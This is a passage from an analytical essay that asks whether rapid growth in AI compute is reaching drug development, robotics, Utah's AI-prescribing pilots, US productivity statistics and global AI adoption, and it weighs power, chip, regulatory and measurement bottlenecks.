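He also separates the time one project takes from the number of projects that can run at once. He guesses that powerful AI could make major biological discoveries at least ten times as often and compress 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. As evidence that intelligence is scarce in biology, he points out that scientists knew of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. The argument is stronger for discoveries than for treatments, because ten times as many drug candidates would need ten times as many trial volunteers, unless the candidates were also better.

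### AI-designed drugs in trials

By July 2025, 117 drug candidates developed with some help from AI had entered human trials, according to *Number of Diseases Cured by AI*, a sceptical public tracker. No regulator had approved one by November 2026. At the usual pass rates, about seven of the 117 would get through Phase 3, so fifteen approvals would be evidence that AI chooses drugs better than people do, but a handful would not.

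The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment on which the FDA should decide in early 2027. Whether AI discovered it is disputable, because its developer, Nimbus, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation and began work around 2016 on a target that scientists already knew. Rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs, is more clearly an AI discovery, because AI chose both the target and the molecule. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained lung capacity. A Phase 3 trial, in which 320 patients will each take part for 52 weeks, began in September 2026.

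*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a peer-reviewed assessment, calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited" (cited in Primack and Rychlewski, *AI is not yet driving drug development*, 2026). AI has become good at finding candidate drugs, but they run into the same trouble as other drugs in Phase 2, when researchers have to show that a drug works in a varied group of patients. Finding a molecule that binds to a target covers only some of the properties a drug needs.

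The assessment attributes much of this to data about cells, which are sometimes too sparse and more often too messy to learn from. This is the second of Amodei's limits, and adding chips doesn't remove it. Drug development is also slow, so few candidates from the latest models can have reached Phase 2 yet. The record so far is therefore better evidence about the AI of several years ago than about today's.

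### Why robots lag behind language models

Much of the laboratory work on a drug consists of handling liquids, cells and animals, so a person or a robot has to do it. The same is true of building, nursing and repairing. Such work is harder for machines than reasoning, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox, which has several causes.

Developers can train models on the large amount of text people have written, but nobody has made a comparable record of physical work, such as the forces in a plumber's wrist. A robot can practise only in real time or in a simulation, and cloth and loose cables are harder to simulate than rigid boxes. Mistakes in physical work, such as flooding a kitchen, are also harder to undo than mistakes in writing. A company also has to manufacture, ship and maintain each robot, whereas it can copy a model to a thousand chips in minutes.

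Bara adds that movement may need far more computation than reasoning. He cites estimates of 10^11 to 10^13 FLOP/s for a language model that reasons, and 10^15 to 10^18 FLOP/s for skilled handling or navigation. At the rates for movement, each robot would need between one and a thousand H100s, and all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could control between 20,000 and 20 million robots. The upper estimate is probably too high. It includes detailed physics simulation, which a robot may not need while it works, and Carlsmith's central estimate for the human brain, which both thinks and controls a body, is only 10^15 FLOP/s.

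At the lower estimate, there is already enough compute, and the number of robots is the constraint. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2024, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. At that rate there would be about 5.5 million by the end of 2026, or one for every 650 of the world's workers. Most of these robots are arms that repeat a programmed motion in a factory. Their number doubles in eight years at 9 per cent annual growth, while the world's AI compute doubles in under eight months at its 2025 rate, when it tripled. Forecasters who expect physical work to speed up along with compute are assuming that robot production will also speed up enormously.

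AI doesn't always need robots to get physical work done. Amodei expects it to direct laboratory staff much as a senior scientist directs graduate students. That would make each experiment more valuable, though the staff would still work at human speed.

### Power, chips and money

Chips are physical goods, so growth in computing capacity faces physical bottlenecks too. If each H100e draws 550 watts, as Dean projects, the 83 million projected for 2027 would need about 46 gigawatts of new data centres in a single year, more than twice what all the chips sold by late 2025 would have drawn.

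At some sites, getting an electricity supply takes longer than building the data centre. Before a grid operator connects a large site, it has to study the effect on the network, and it may have to build lines or a substation. If this takes four years, a site opening at the end of 2027 had to apply in 2023, when the whole world had under 2 million H100e of computing capacity. Some data centre operators avoid this wait by installing their own generators, but they may also have to wait for turbines and fuel.

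Chips are scarce as well. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that the price of renting them had risen about 30 per cent that year. New chip and memory factories take years to build, and export controls affect who gets chips more than how many there are.

Nearly $1 trillion a year goes into AI chips and data centres, equal to almost 1 per cent of the world's output or about 3 per cent of America's. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their spending by about 70 per cent a year, and each dollar buys roughly 30 per cent more compute than it did the year before.

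The next table combines these figures, starting from the projection above of 53 million H100e at the end of 2026, including 33 million added that year for $1 trillion. It assumes that no chips wear out. Matching the computing capacity of all human brains, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, takes 8.3 billion H100e.

| | Spending stays at $1 trillion a year | Spending grows 70% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Stock, end of 2028 | 150 million H100e | 290 million H100e |
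| Stock, end of 2030 | 320 million H100e | 1.4 billion H100e |
| Spending in 2030 | $1 trillion | $8.4 trillion |
| Parity | 2042 | Early 2033 |

Tripling the stock every year gave parity in mid-2031. On the faster path in the table, spending in 2032 would be $24 trillion, about a fifth of today's world output. That is hard to imagine unless AI has already transformed the economy. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) estimates that the boom could need investment of 3.6 per cent of GDP a year through 2032. If this refers to American GDP, that is about $1.2 trillion a year at today's size, much closer to the slower path. Even on the slower path, the stock grows sixfold in the four years to 2030.

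The cloud companies already spend most of their operating profits on the build-out, and Brookings expects them to finance more of it with debt. Lenders will want to see AI earning money. A forecast of compute for the 2030s therefore depends on the same economic effect it is used to predict. If firms adopt AI slowly, the number of chips will probably grow more slowly too.

### Utah's pilots for AI prescribing

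Even when AI can do a job and the chips are available, the law may reserve the job for a licensed person, as it does with prescribing medicine. According to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically don't let AI programs handle prescriptions. Utah officials waived the requirements for selected companies, and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

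Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office and the agency that regulates a profession can together waive a state rule for one company and one product. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a waiver can last up to 12 months, with up to two extensions of the same length. The state can end the waiver at any time.

Nolla Health's pilot lets AI issue first prescriptions for acne. The system uses photographs of the face and answers to set questions to choose a treatment, and it can choose only from preapproved creams and gels. It must turn away anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne, or refer them to a doctor. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes how the doctors' supervision loosens.

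| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 100 | Approve each prescription before it goes out |
| Two | 500 | Review prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them |
| Three | Remainder of the year, to 5 October 2027 | Review a sample every week |

The office's own description of such pilots is somewhat stricter in places. Two physicians check every prescription at the start, and a company can apply to move on only if the physicians agree with the AI at least 95 per cent of the time and the AI has refused every case it should have.

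The stages affect output more than any increase in compute does. Suppose a physician takes three minutes to review a prescription. However fast the chips are, an hour of the physician's time covers 20 patients if every prescription needs a review, and 200 if only a tenth of them do.

A better model would be more likely to pass, though. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96 per cent of its recommendations. If the true rate is 96 per cent, the AI would fall below the 95 per cent bar by chance in about one in five samples of 100. At 99 per cent, it would almost never fall short. Compute can therefore speed up legal permission when it makes a model more reliable, but someone still has to treat the patients and collect the evidence.

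### A slower pilot

Utah's first pilot of AI prescription renewals, by the company Doctronic, has moved slowly, even though renewing a prescription that a doctor has already written seems easier than writing a new one. The pilot covers 191 common drugs, and *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, put the charge to patients at $4. Seven months after the partnership began, physicians were still approving every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

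In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91 per cent of them. Including a second physician's opinion raised the figure to 97 per cent. When the AI declined to renew, physicians thought it too cautious 31 per cent of the time. According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. However, the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

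The main obstacle was trust. In April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately and complained that it had learned of the project only after the system was live. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was reviewing every renewal, and it promised to involve the board more. The state and the board then set up a joint working group.

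The office has also tightened the rule for when physicians can stop approving each prescription. Doctronic originally needed 250 filled prescriptions in total, but now it needs 250 in each group of drugs. A group that makes up 2 per cent of requests would reach 250 only after 12,500 requests overall.

Whether the delay helps or harms people depends on how good the system is, which nobody could tell early on. About three months in, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefits, because the office had scheduled most measurements of benefits for later stages.

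### When rules speed up adoption

Amodei says regulation or misplaced fear has greatly reduced the effect of some technologies, such as nuclear power and supersonic flight. Unclear rules can also slow a technology's adoption, especially when nobody knows who is liable for a mistake.

Suppose using AI to renew a prescription saves a clinic $10, and one renewal in 10,000 causes harm that costs $50,000 to put right. The expected cost of harm is $5 a renewal, so using the AI is worthwhile. If the law is unclear, however, the clinic, the doctor and the software company may each fear having to pay the whole bill and set aside $5. The total of $15 would exceed the $10 saving, so nobody would use the system. A rule that makes any one of them solely liable removes the problem, as long as that party can buy insurance or charge for the risk.

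Under Utah's agreements, a licensed physician is the prescriber of record for every prescription, and the company must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or set aside its own funds. The contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars the company from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of service, and patients keep their right to sue. The waiver protects the company only against enforcement of the specific state rules it names.

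Utah's permission doesn't settle every legal question, because a state can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed the FDA's permission before the pilot. Product approval is separate from the licensing of the people who prescribe, so a company could meet all of Utah's requirements and still have to stop. No one has shown that clearer liability increased the use of AI in Utah. Two of the three pilots the state added in autumn 2026 had not begun by early October.

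### How far AI can loosen these limits

People who expect fast change have a good reply to these arguments. Amodei writes that over time intelligence "routes around" the other factors. AI might design trials that need fewer patients, simulate experiments that now take months, or run laboratory robots through the night. It might also help reform the rules.

AI already helps with the paperwork of clinical trials, but Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor at NaviMed Capital, fears that it will be limited to easy jobs such as statistics and medical writing. He fears it won't reduce the largest costs, which come from enrolling and monitoring patients at hundreds or thousands of sites. Moderna and Merck have also used AI in a Phase 3 trial to choose which features of each patient's tumour to target. This tailors the treatment to the patient but doesn't shorten the trial.

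Simulation could save the most time, since it might replace some animal experiments and show which drugs will fail before anyone gives them to patients. But it depends on data that drug researchers lack. Derek Lowe, who writes about the pharmaceutical industry, doubts that anyone knows how to clean up the existing data for machine learning, or whether it can be done. Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners, who expects AI to transform the industry eventually, says AI first needs more data on cells and populations, and faster regulation. The experiments that would supply the missing data have to happen in laboratories, so for some years simulation may create more physical work than it saves.

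A laboratory that used robots to work 168 hours a week instead of 40 could run about four times as many experiments. Its cells would grow no faster, so a project made of 20 experiments in sequence would still take at least as long as 20 cultures take to grow. AI would shorten the project mainly by learning enough from each experiment to need, say, ten instead of 20.

Better control software could also let existing robots do more kinds of work. This is the quickest way for compute to affect physical tasks because it needs no new factories. Nobody has yet shown it across an industry. Better evidence on drugs is coming, but more compute can't speed it up. Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial began in September 2026 and each patient takes part for a year, so its full results can't arrive before autumn 2027.

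## Did growth in compute show up in the economy?

National statistics combine a technology's effects across all firms. The statistics on computers go back more than fifty years, which is long enough to test whether growth in compute predicts growth in output.

### The computer era

Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated the world's computing capacity from 1986 to 2007. By 2007, general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions a second. Their capacity had grown by 58 per cent a year, or about 15,000-fold in 21 years. The annual rate was ten times that of US GDP, according to *How much information is there in the world?* (2011), a summary of the study. This implies that GDP grew by nearly 6 per cent a year, so the figure must include inflation. After inflation, the US economy slightly less than doubled over the same period.

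*Why AI is raising worker productivity* quotes a 1987 remark by the economist Robert Solow: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". US output per hour had been growing by about 1.5 per cent a year since 1973, roughly half its earlier post-war pace. Growth rose to about 3 per cent a year between 1995 and 2004, then fell back to about 1.5 per cent in the years up to the pandemic.

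The revival is the best evidence that growth in compute eventually raised productivity. Computer makers became far more productive, and so did wholesalers and retailers, which reorganised their stock and deliveries around the new machines. But compute was a poor predictor of the timing. It was growing rapidly when Solow made his remark in 1987, and the productivity slowdown began about three years before Hilbert and López's figures end in 2007. A forecaster in 1987 who knew how compute would grow could not have used that to predict when the revival or the slowdown would begin.

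Over a longer period, the 100-million-fold rise in desktop computing power that Jones describes came with no lasting change in economic growth. According to Conversable Economist, average US income kept growing by about 2 per cent a year, as it had since 1870. At that rate, income reaches only 2.7 times its starting level in fifty years.

Computers' small share of income helps to explain the gap. Jones attributes that small share to prices falling about as fast as quantities rose. If the amount of computing grows by 58 per cent a year while spending on it grows by 6 per cent, the price per unit must fall by a third every year.

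The share matters because growth in an input raises output roughly in proportion to the input's share of income. Jones finds that information technology as a whole earns 3 to 4.5 per cent of all income. If computers earned 1 per cent, growth in computing of 58 per cent a year would have added about half a percentage point to annual output growth. Over 21 years, a 15,000-fold increase in computing would have made the economy about a tenth larger.

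Steady growth doesn't prove that computers had little effect, though. Jones suggests that inventions such as electricity, engines and semiconductors may have kept growth from slowing. If so, growth without computers would have been below 2 per cent, but the statistics can't show how far below.

### The wait for electric motors

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David answered Solow by comparing computers to electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first American power station in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in US factories. Their share reached about half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged in the following decade.

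Steam-powered factories had one large engine that turned shafts and belts running through the whole building. At first, many owners replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept everything else. Most of the gain came later, when each machine had its own motor and builders could put up single-storey factories with the machines arranged in the order of the work. Owners had little reason to rebuild while their old factories were still usable, so the change took as long as those buildings lasted.

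Someone who used generating capacity in 1900 to judge electricity's economic importance would have been right, but roughly twenty years early. David's comparison suggested that computers would follow the same path, and the revival in productivity growth after 1995 seemed to support him.

A weakness of this argument is that people choose electricity as the example because it eventually raised productivity, and technologies that never raised it don't become famous cases of delay. The history shows that a large effect can follow a long wait, but not that one usually does.

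### AI chips and American productivity since 2022

The next table shows the world's stock of AI chips alongside growth in US labour productivity outside farming. CME Group reported the productivity figures for 2023 to 2025 in early 2026, and the latest figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

| Year | AI chips at year end (million H100e) | Growth in US output per hour |
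|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.7 | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 6.7 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 2026 | 53 (projected) | 2.1% (year to the third quarter) |

Productivity grew fastest in 2024 and then slowed, while the stock of AI chips kept roughly tripling each year. We can use the computer era to estimate roughly how much growth to expect from more compute. If all of the 2 per cent annual growth in output per hour between 1986 and 2007 came from computing, which grew by 58 per cent a year, then each doubling of compute raised productivity by 3 per cent. At that rate, tripling compute every year would raise productivity by almost 5 per cent a year, more than twice the actual growth. It is generous to attribute all past growth to compute, and the estimate also assumes that AI chips were all the world's computing, which was not true in 2022.

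The published figures are also noisy. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) covers the same quarter as the 2.1 per cent in the table. The 3.6 per cent is growth from the previous quarter, scaled up to a yearly rate, so the actual rise over the quarter was about 0.9 per cent. The same measure reached 5.2 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, so choosing a single quarter can make it look as if there was an AI boom.

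Revisions add further uncertainty. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised its estimate of average productivity growth over the current business cycle from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent a year. It did so because it found that people had worked fewer hours than it first thought, not because it found any extra output.

That revision is twice as large as the effect executives report. In the survey of nearly 6,000 firms, they credited AI with about 0.3 per cent over three years, or 0.1 points a year. Even an effect of 0.3 points a year would be hard to detect, because annual growth between 2023 and 2025 typically differed from its average by about half a point. Confirming such an effect would therefore take about a dozen years of national figures. But the figures can rule out a very large effect. If AI were already adding two points a year, growth of 2.1 per cent would mean that every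 other source of productivity growth had almost stopped.

### What researchers at the Federal Reserve measured

The fullest assessment so far is *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by four economists at the US central bank. Working mostly in June 2026, they examined investment, adoption, prices, jobs and productivity. They conclude that AI's effect on total productivity appears small so far. US productivity growth has risen in recent years, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code).

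More than 40 per cent of workers use AI at work, but only about 10 per cent do so daily, according to 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese account of a Federal Reserve paper. Firms tend to use AI in a few departments, such as IT, marketing and finance, and less in research and development, where it could do most for long-run growth.

The clearest effects are in prices and hiring. A group of consumer goods that includes computers, software and audio equipment had been falling in price by about 3 per cent a year. In the 12 months to March 2026 its price rose by almost 8 per cent, partly because data centres were competing for memory chips and storage. Carollo and colleagues also cite a study of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Their employment fell by 16 per cent relative to other workers after language models arrived, mainly because firms hired fewer of them.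 These occupations are too small a part of the workforce for the fall to show clearly in total employment.

In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), also at the central bank, sorted industries by how exposed their work is to AI. Productivity grows fastest in the most exposed group, which includes information, finance and professional services. But each group's trend has been fairly steady, whereas an AI effect should have widened the gap between groups after 2022.

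Statisticians could be missing part of the effect because the national accounts have no separate entry for AI. Highfill and Samuels, in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, estimated AI's effect indirectly for the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that calculates US GDP. In their main model, AI raises productivity and reduces the inputs an industry needs. The results became less robust when they changed their assumptions about when AI had spread, which nobody recorded.

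None of these researchers expects the effect to stay small. Carollo and colleagues think it likely that AI will have large, lasting effects on productivity and that most of the transition is still ahead.

### Building data centres and using them

Compute affects GDP in two ways. Spending on building data centres counts toward GDP while it happens, and using them may let people produce more with the same effort for as long as the data centres run. Forecasts that AI will transform the economy are about the second effect, but the data-centre boom is mostly evidence of the first.

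In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026), who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated how building data centres, by itself, affected the US economy. Spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them was about 2.5 per cent of GDP, or $840 billion a year. Furman took only the part above the 2015 to 2022 trend, which reached 1.3 per cent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, and entered it into the Federal Reserve's main forecasting model, a set of 284 equations for the US economy. In the model, GDP was 0.3 per cent higher and unemployment about 0.1 percentage points lower than they would have been without the extra spending.

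Imports explain almost all of the difference between 1.3 and 0.3 per cent. When an American company buys a $30,000 chip made in Taiwan, statisticians add $30,000 to investment and subtract $30,000 for imports, so US GDP doesn't change. Furman assumes that imports make up 75 per cent of the extra spending overall, including about 90 per cent of spending on computers and 10 per cent of spending on construction. That leaves a quarter of the 1.3 per cent, or about 0.3 per cent.

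The boom in share prices has mattered about as much, because shareholders who feel richer spend more. Including this spending raises Furman's estimate to 0.6 per cent of GDP. That part of the effect depends on investors' expectations of future profits, which may be wrong.

The spending also competes with other uses of money and materials. In Furman's simulation, the central bank raises interest rates to contain inflation, which reduces house building and other investment. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) reports that lower housing investment is, for now, offsetting the pressure data centres put on rates. Domestic supply has adjusted little. US manufacturing capacity has grown almost entirely in computers, communications equipment and semiconductors, which make up about 3 per cent of factory output, according to the Kansas City Fed's *Has the Investment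 Boom Expanded U.S. Productive Capacity?*

The effect of building on GDP also depends on the level of spending rather than the stock of compute. If spending settles at 1.6 per cent of GDP above trend, Furman's model has GDP levelling off by the end of 2028 at about 0.45 per cent above its path without the boom, even as the number of chips keeps rising quickly. If the boom ended and the share-price gains vanished, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, although all the data centres would remain.

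Furman left the productivity gains from using AI out of the simulation. He believes they have begun, but his evidence is modest: "If you squint, you can see signs of it".

### Why other estimates are larger

Estimates of the building effect differ mainly in what they count. In the table, estimates of the same boom differ by up to a factor of eight.

| What the estimate counts | Share of US GDP, third quarter of 2026 |
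|---|---|
| All spending on data centres and their equipment | 2.5% |
| The part above the 2015–2022 trend | 1.3% |
| The part above trend, if half goes on imports | 0.65% |
| Furman's simulation, with three-quarters on imports | 0.3% |
| Furman's simulation, with the share boom | 0.6% |

The third row uses Carollo and colleagues' estimate of the share of data-centre spending that goes to imports. Furman thinks trade data could support a share higher than his own. On either estimate, a large part of the benefit goes to the economies that make the equipment, such as Taiwan and South Korea.

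Estimates also look larger when they divide the extra spending by GDP growth instead of by GDP. That spending rose by about 0.6 per cent of GDP a year from mid-2024, which is nearly a quarter of all growth in an economy growing by 2.5 per cent a year. After subtracting imports, the share falls to about 6 per cent. In a weak quarter, the same spending can look like most of the growth because total growth is small.

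Soto and colleagues include software and power plants in their approximation, so they count more than Furman does. They also subtract imports, and find that the contribution varies widely from quarter to quarter. The economist Menzie Chinn calculated in *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) that in the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and semiconductors took away. He leaves out the construction of data centres and power plants, where most of the domestic work is.

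### Late, uncounted or hidden by reorganisation

People who expect compute to matter have three replies to the small numbers, and each has some force.

One reply is that the economic effect of compute is delayed. ChatGPT is four years old, whereas 24 years passed between the first commercial microprocessor and the productivity revival of 1995. This reply can be tested only if its supporters say how long the delay should be. Suppose AI compute affects productivity after five years. The twelvefold increase in AI chips between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025 should then show up between 2028 and 2030. If growth in output per hour were still near 2 per cent in 2031, supporters would have to give up the claim or assume a longer delay, and extending the delay each time would make the claim untestable.

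Another reply is that GDP leaves out some of what AI produces. Someone who gets free advice from AI instead of paying a lawyer $200 is no worse off, but GDP falls by $200. In a 2025 survey, about half of American adults used AI outside work, mostly to look things up and to write. If half of all adults, about 130 million people, each valued such use at $1,000 a year more than they paid, the total would be $130 billion, or about 0.4 per cent of GDP. Spread over the years since ChatGPT appeared, that would add about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth.

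Poor measurement within business could hide more of the gains from AI. Statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, as Soto and colleagues note. If a consultancy uses AI to write the same reports for half the price, and the price index misses the discount, the statistics record half the output. The problem may be worse for AI than for earlier machines. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of American executives in which gains seemed to come mainly from new products and stronger demand, and less from cost cutting. Better products are hard to measure. Measured gains also lagged behind the gains executives perceived, which could mean the statistics are too low or the executives too hopeful.

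However, services were already hard to measure before AI. Bad measurement can hide an acceleration only if the understatement of growth has increased by about as much as growth itself.

The most carefully worked-out reply is the productivity J-curve, a term the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson introduced in a 2021 paper. When firms adopt a new technology, they spend time on retraining and redesigning their work. Statisticians count those hours but not the better procedures that result, because firms don't sell them. Measured productivity therefore falls at first. Later it grows faster than true productivity, because firms are benefiting from an asset that never entered the accounts. Plotted over time, measured productivity forms a J shape.

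Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year. In the first year, ten of them spend all their time reorganising the firm around AI. Output drops from $10 million to $9 million, so measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, although the ten employees may have created procedures worth $1 million. Two years later, all 100 are back at their usual work and output is $11.5 million. Measured productivity has risen by 28 per cent since the low point, but the firm is only 15 per cent more productive than at the start.

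Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting such hidden investments in computer hardware and software would have put US total factor productivity about 16 per cent above the official level by the end of 2017, a gap that built up over decades.

The J-curve can hide a gain in the AI period only while firms spend a growing share of working hours on reorganising. If they spent a steady 2 per cent, measured productivity would be 2 per cent too low every year, but its growth rate would be correct. Hiding one point of growth a year would take an extra 1 per cent of hours each year, or 24 more minutes a week for every full-time employee, reaching about an hour and a half a week after four years. American employees use AI for only 1.8 hours a week, so it is hard to believe that they spend nearly as long preparing for it. A hidden gain of a few tenths of a point a year is much more plausible.

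### Data that would separate a lag from a weak link

Two explanations fit the productivity figures for 2026. More compute today may raise output only after a delay, or a weak link may be holding output back, in which case much of today's extra compute will add little until someone finds a way to do the scarce task. A forecaster needs evidence that distinguishes them.

| Evidence | If the effect is late | If a weak link holds it back |
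|---|---|---|
| Firms that reorganised around AI years ago | Gains keep growing with time | Gains level off early |
| Work that follows what AI does, such as checking and approval | Queues shorten as firms adjust | Queues grow, and pay for the people who do this work rises |
| Sectors most exposed to AI | Productivity pulls ahead and they keep their share of spending | Productivity pulls ahead, but falling prices shrink their share |
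| Income earned by AI and computers | Share of output rises for many years | Share stays flat or falls, as it did for computers after the 1990s |

As an example of the second row, suppose AI triples the code that a software company's programmers write, but the company releases no more features than before. If reviewers are still learning to handle the extra code, the backlog of code awaiting review should shrink within a year or two. If each change needs the judgement of a few people who know the whole system, the backlog will keep growing and the company will bid up their salaries.

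Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a widening gap in productivity growth between sectors that are more and less exposed to AI. A widening gap would be good evidence that AI had started to raise productivity, and it should appear long before any change in the national total. If exposed sectors produce 30 per cent of output and AI adds one point a year to their productivity growth, the total rises by only 0.3 points. But the gap alone can't separate the two explanations, because both predict it, and what happens to prices and spending matters just as much. Computer makers became vastly more productive for decades while the economy as a whole kept growing at its usual rate.

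Most of the evidence in the table doesn't yet exist. The Census Bureau's survey of firms, published every two weeks, records whether a firm used AI recently but little about how intensively. In *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organisation, lists basic facts that researchers still need, including how many firms and workers use AI and what they use it for. Asking firms how many hours a week their staff use AI, and in what year they last redesigned a process around it, would also help with the first row of the table.

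Comparing firms that reorganise early with those that reorganise later would mislead, because the early ones are probably better managed. Researchers would learn more from companies that introduce the same system in different branches at different times, ideally in random order. If the branches that started two years earlier keep pulling ahead of the newer ones, delayed benefits are the better explanation. If the newer branches catch up within months and all branches then stop improving, more chips are unlikely to help until the firm finds what is holding them back.

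## Compute and the balance of power between countries and companies

The United States has more AI compute than all other countries combined, yet it ranks 21st by the share of working-age people who use AI. This suggests that a country's compute does not determine how quickly AI changes its society.

### Where the chips are

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, based on customs records and estimates of domestic production. Those shares would put about 14 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 in the United States and 2 million in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier count of large installations, found 75 per cent of the performance in its dataset in the United States and 15 per cent in China.

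The Chinese figure is less certain because smugglers bring in chips that American export controls forbid. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total. If the estimate for the other two-thirds is right, China's share of world compute could be between 8 and 15 per cent.

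Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which customs records list under other places. Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips to rent out to Alibaba and other Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's compute. Combining his estimate with Epoch AI's gives Chinese companies about 2.6 million H100e, or 13 per cent of the world's stock. The American share of use is lower than 72 per cent because data centres in the United States also serve customers abroad.

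### Where people use AI

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI.

| Place | Share using generative AI, early 2026 | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% | 1 |
| Singapore | 63.4% | 2 |
| Norway | 48.6% | 3 |
| France | 47.8% | 5 |
| United Kingdom | 42.2% | 8 |
| South Korea | 37.1% | 16 |
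| United States | 31.3% | 21 |
| World | 17.8% | – |

The United States has about 60 times as much AI compute per person as the rest of the world, but the share of its people who use AI is less than twice the world average.

Microsoft can see which AI sites people visit on Windows computers whose owners share data with the company. In *Measuring AI Diffusion*, Misra, Wang and colleagues multiply the share of these people who use AI by the estimated share of the population with a computer, then add an allowance for phones. Suppose 40 per cent of a country's Windows users visit AI sites and 60 per cent of its people have a computer. The method then estimates that 24 per cent of the population use AI on a computer. If another estimate puts phone use at 24 per cent too, the method gives a total of 42 per cent, because it assumes that using AI on a phone is independent of using it on a computer.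 If the phone users and computer users are the same people, the true total is 24 per cent.

According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), a single visit to any of 19 AI tools counts as use, so the measure does not distinguish a programmer who runs agents all day from someone who once asked for a recipe. The estimate may also be too low for the United States, where about half of adults said in a 2025 survey that they used AI outside work. Differences of a few places in the ranking therefore mean little. Microsoft has too little data from China to compare it usefully with the United States, the comparison that matters most for the balance of power.

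### Income, skills and language

AI use follows income closely. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between the share of people who use AI and GDP per person, where 1 would mean identical rankings, but they didn't test compute. Part of the correlation comes from their method, because multiplying by the number of people with computers raises the estimates for rich countries.

The United States and Denmark have fewer AI users than expected for their incomes. Misra and colleagues mention public opinion, education, regulation and the use of AI at work as possible reasons.

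Microsoft's comparison of richer and poorer countries, which it calls the Global North and South, shows at which stages people drop out before they start using AI.

| Share of people | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| With electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Who use the internet | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| With basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Who use generative AI | 27.5% | 15.4% |

People in the Global North are 1.8 times as likely to use AI as people in the Global South. But assuming that only people with digital skills use AI, 39 per cent of them use it in the North and 32 per cent in the South, a ratio of 1.2. In Zambia, 12 per cent of working-age people use AI, but 34 per cent of those with internet access do. More chips in Zambia would not help people who aren't online.

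Better models raise AI use, wherever the chips are. The share of South Koreans using AI rose from 26 to 37 per cent between June 2025 and March 2026. ChatGPT use there surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better at Korean. The world's total compute can therefore affect South Korea by improving the models available there, even if a country's own compute predicts little about how many of its people use AI. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* concluded from the American case that leading in infrastructure and models doesn't by itself bring broad adoption.

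### A sevenfold gap in chips and a seven-month gap in ability

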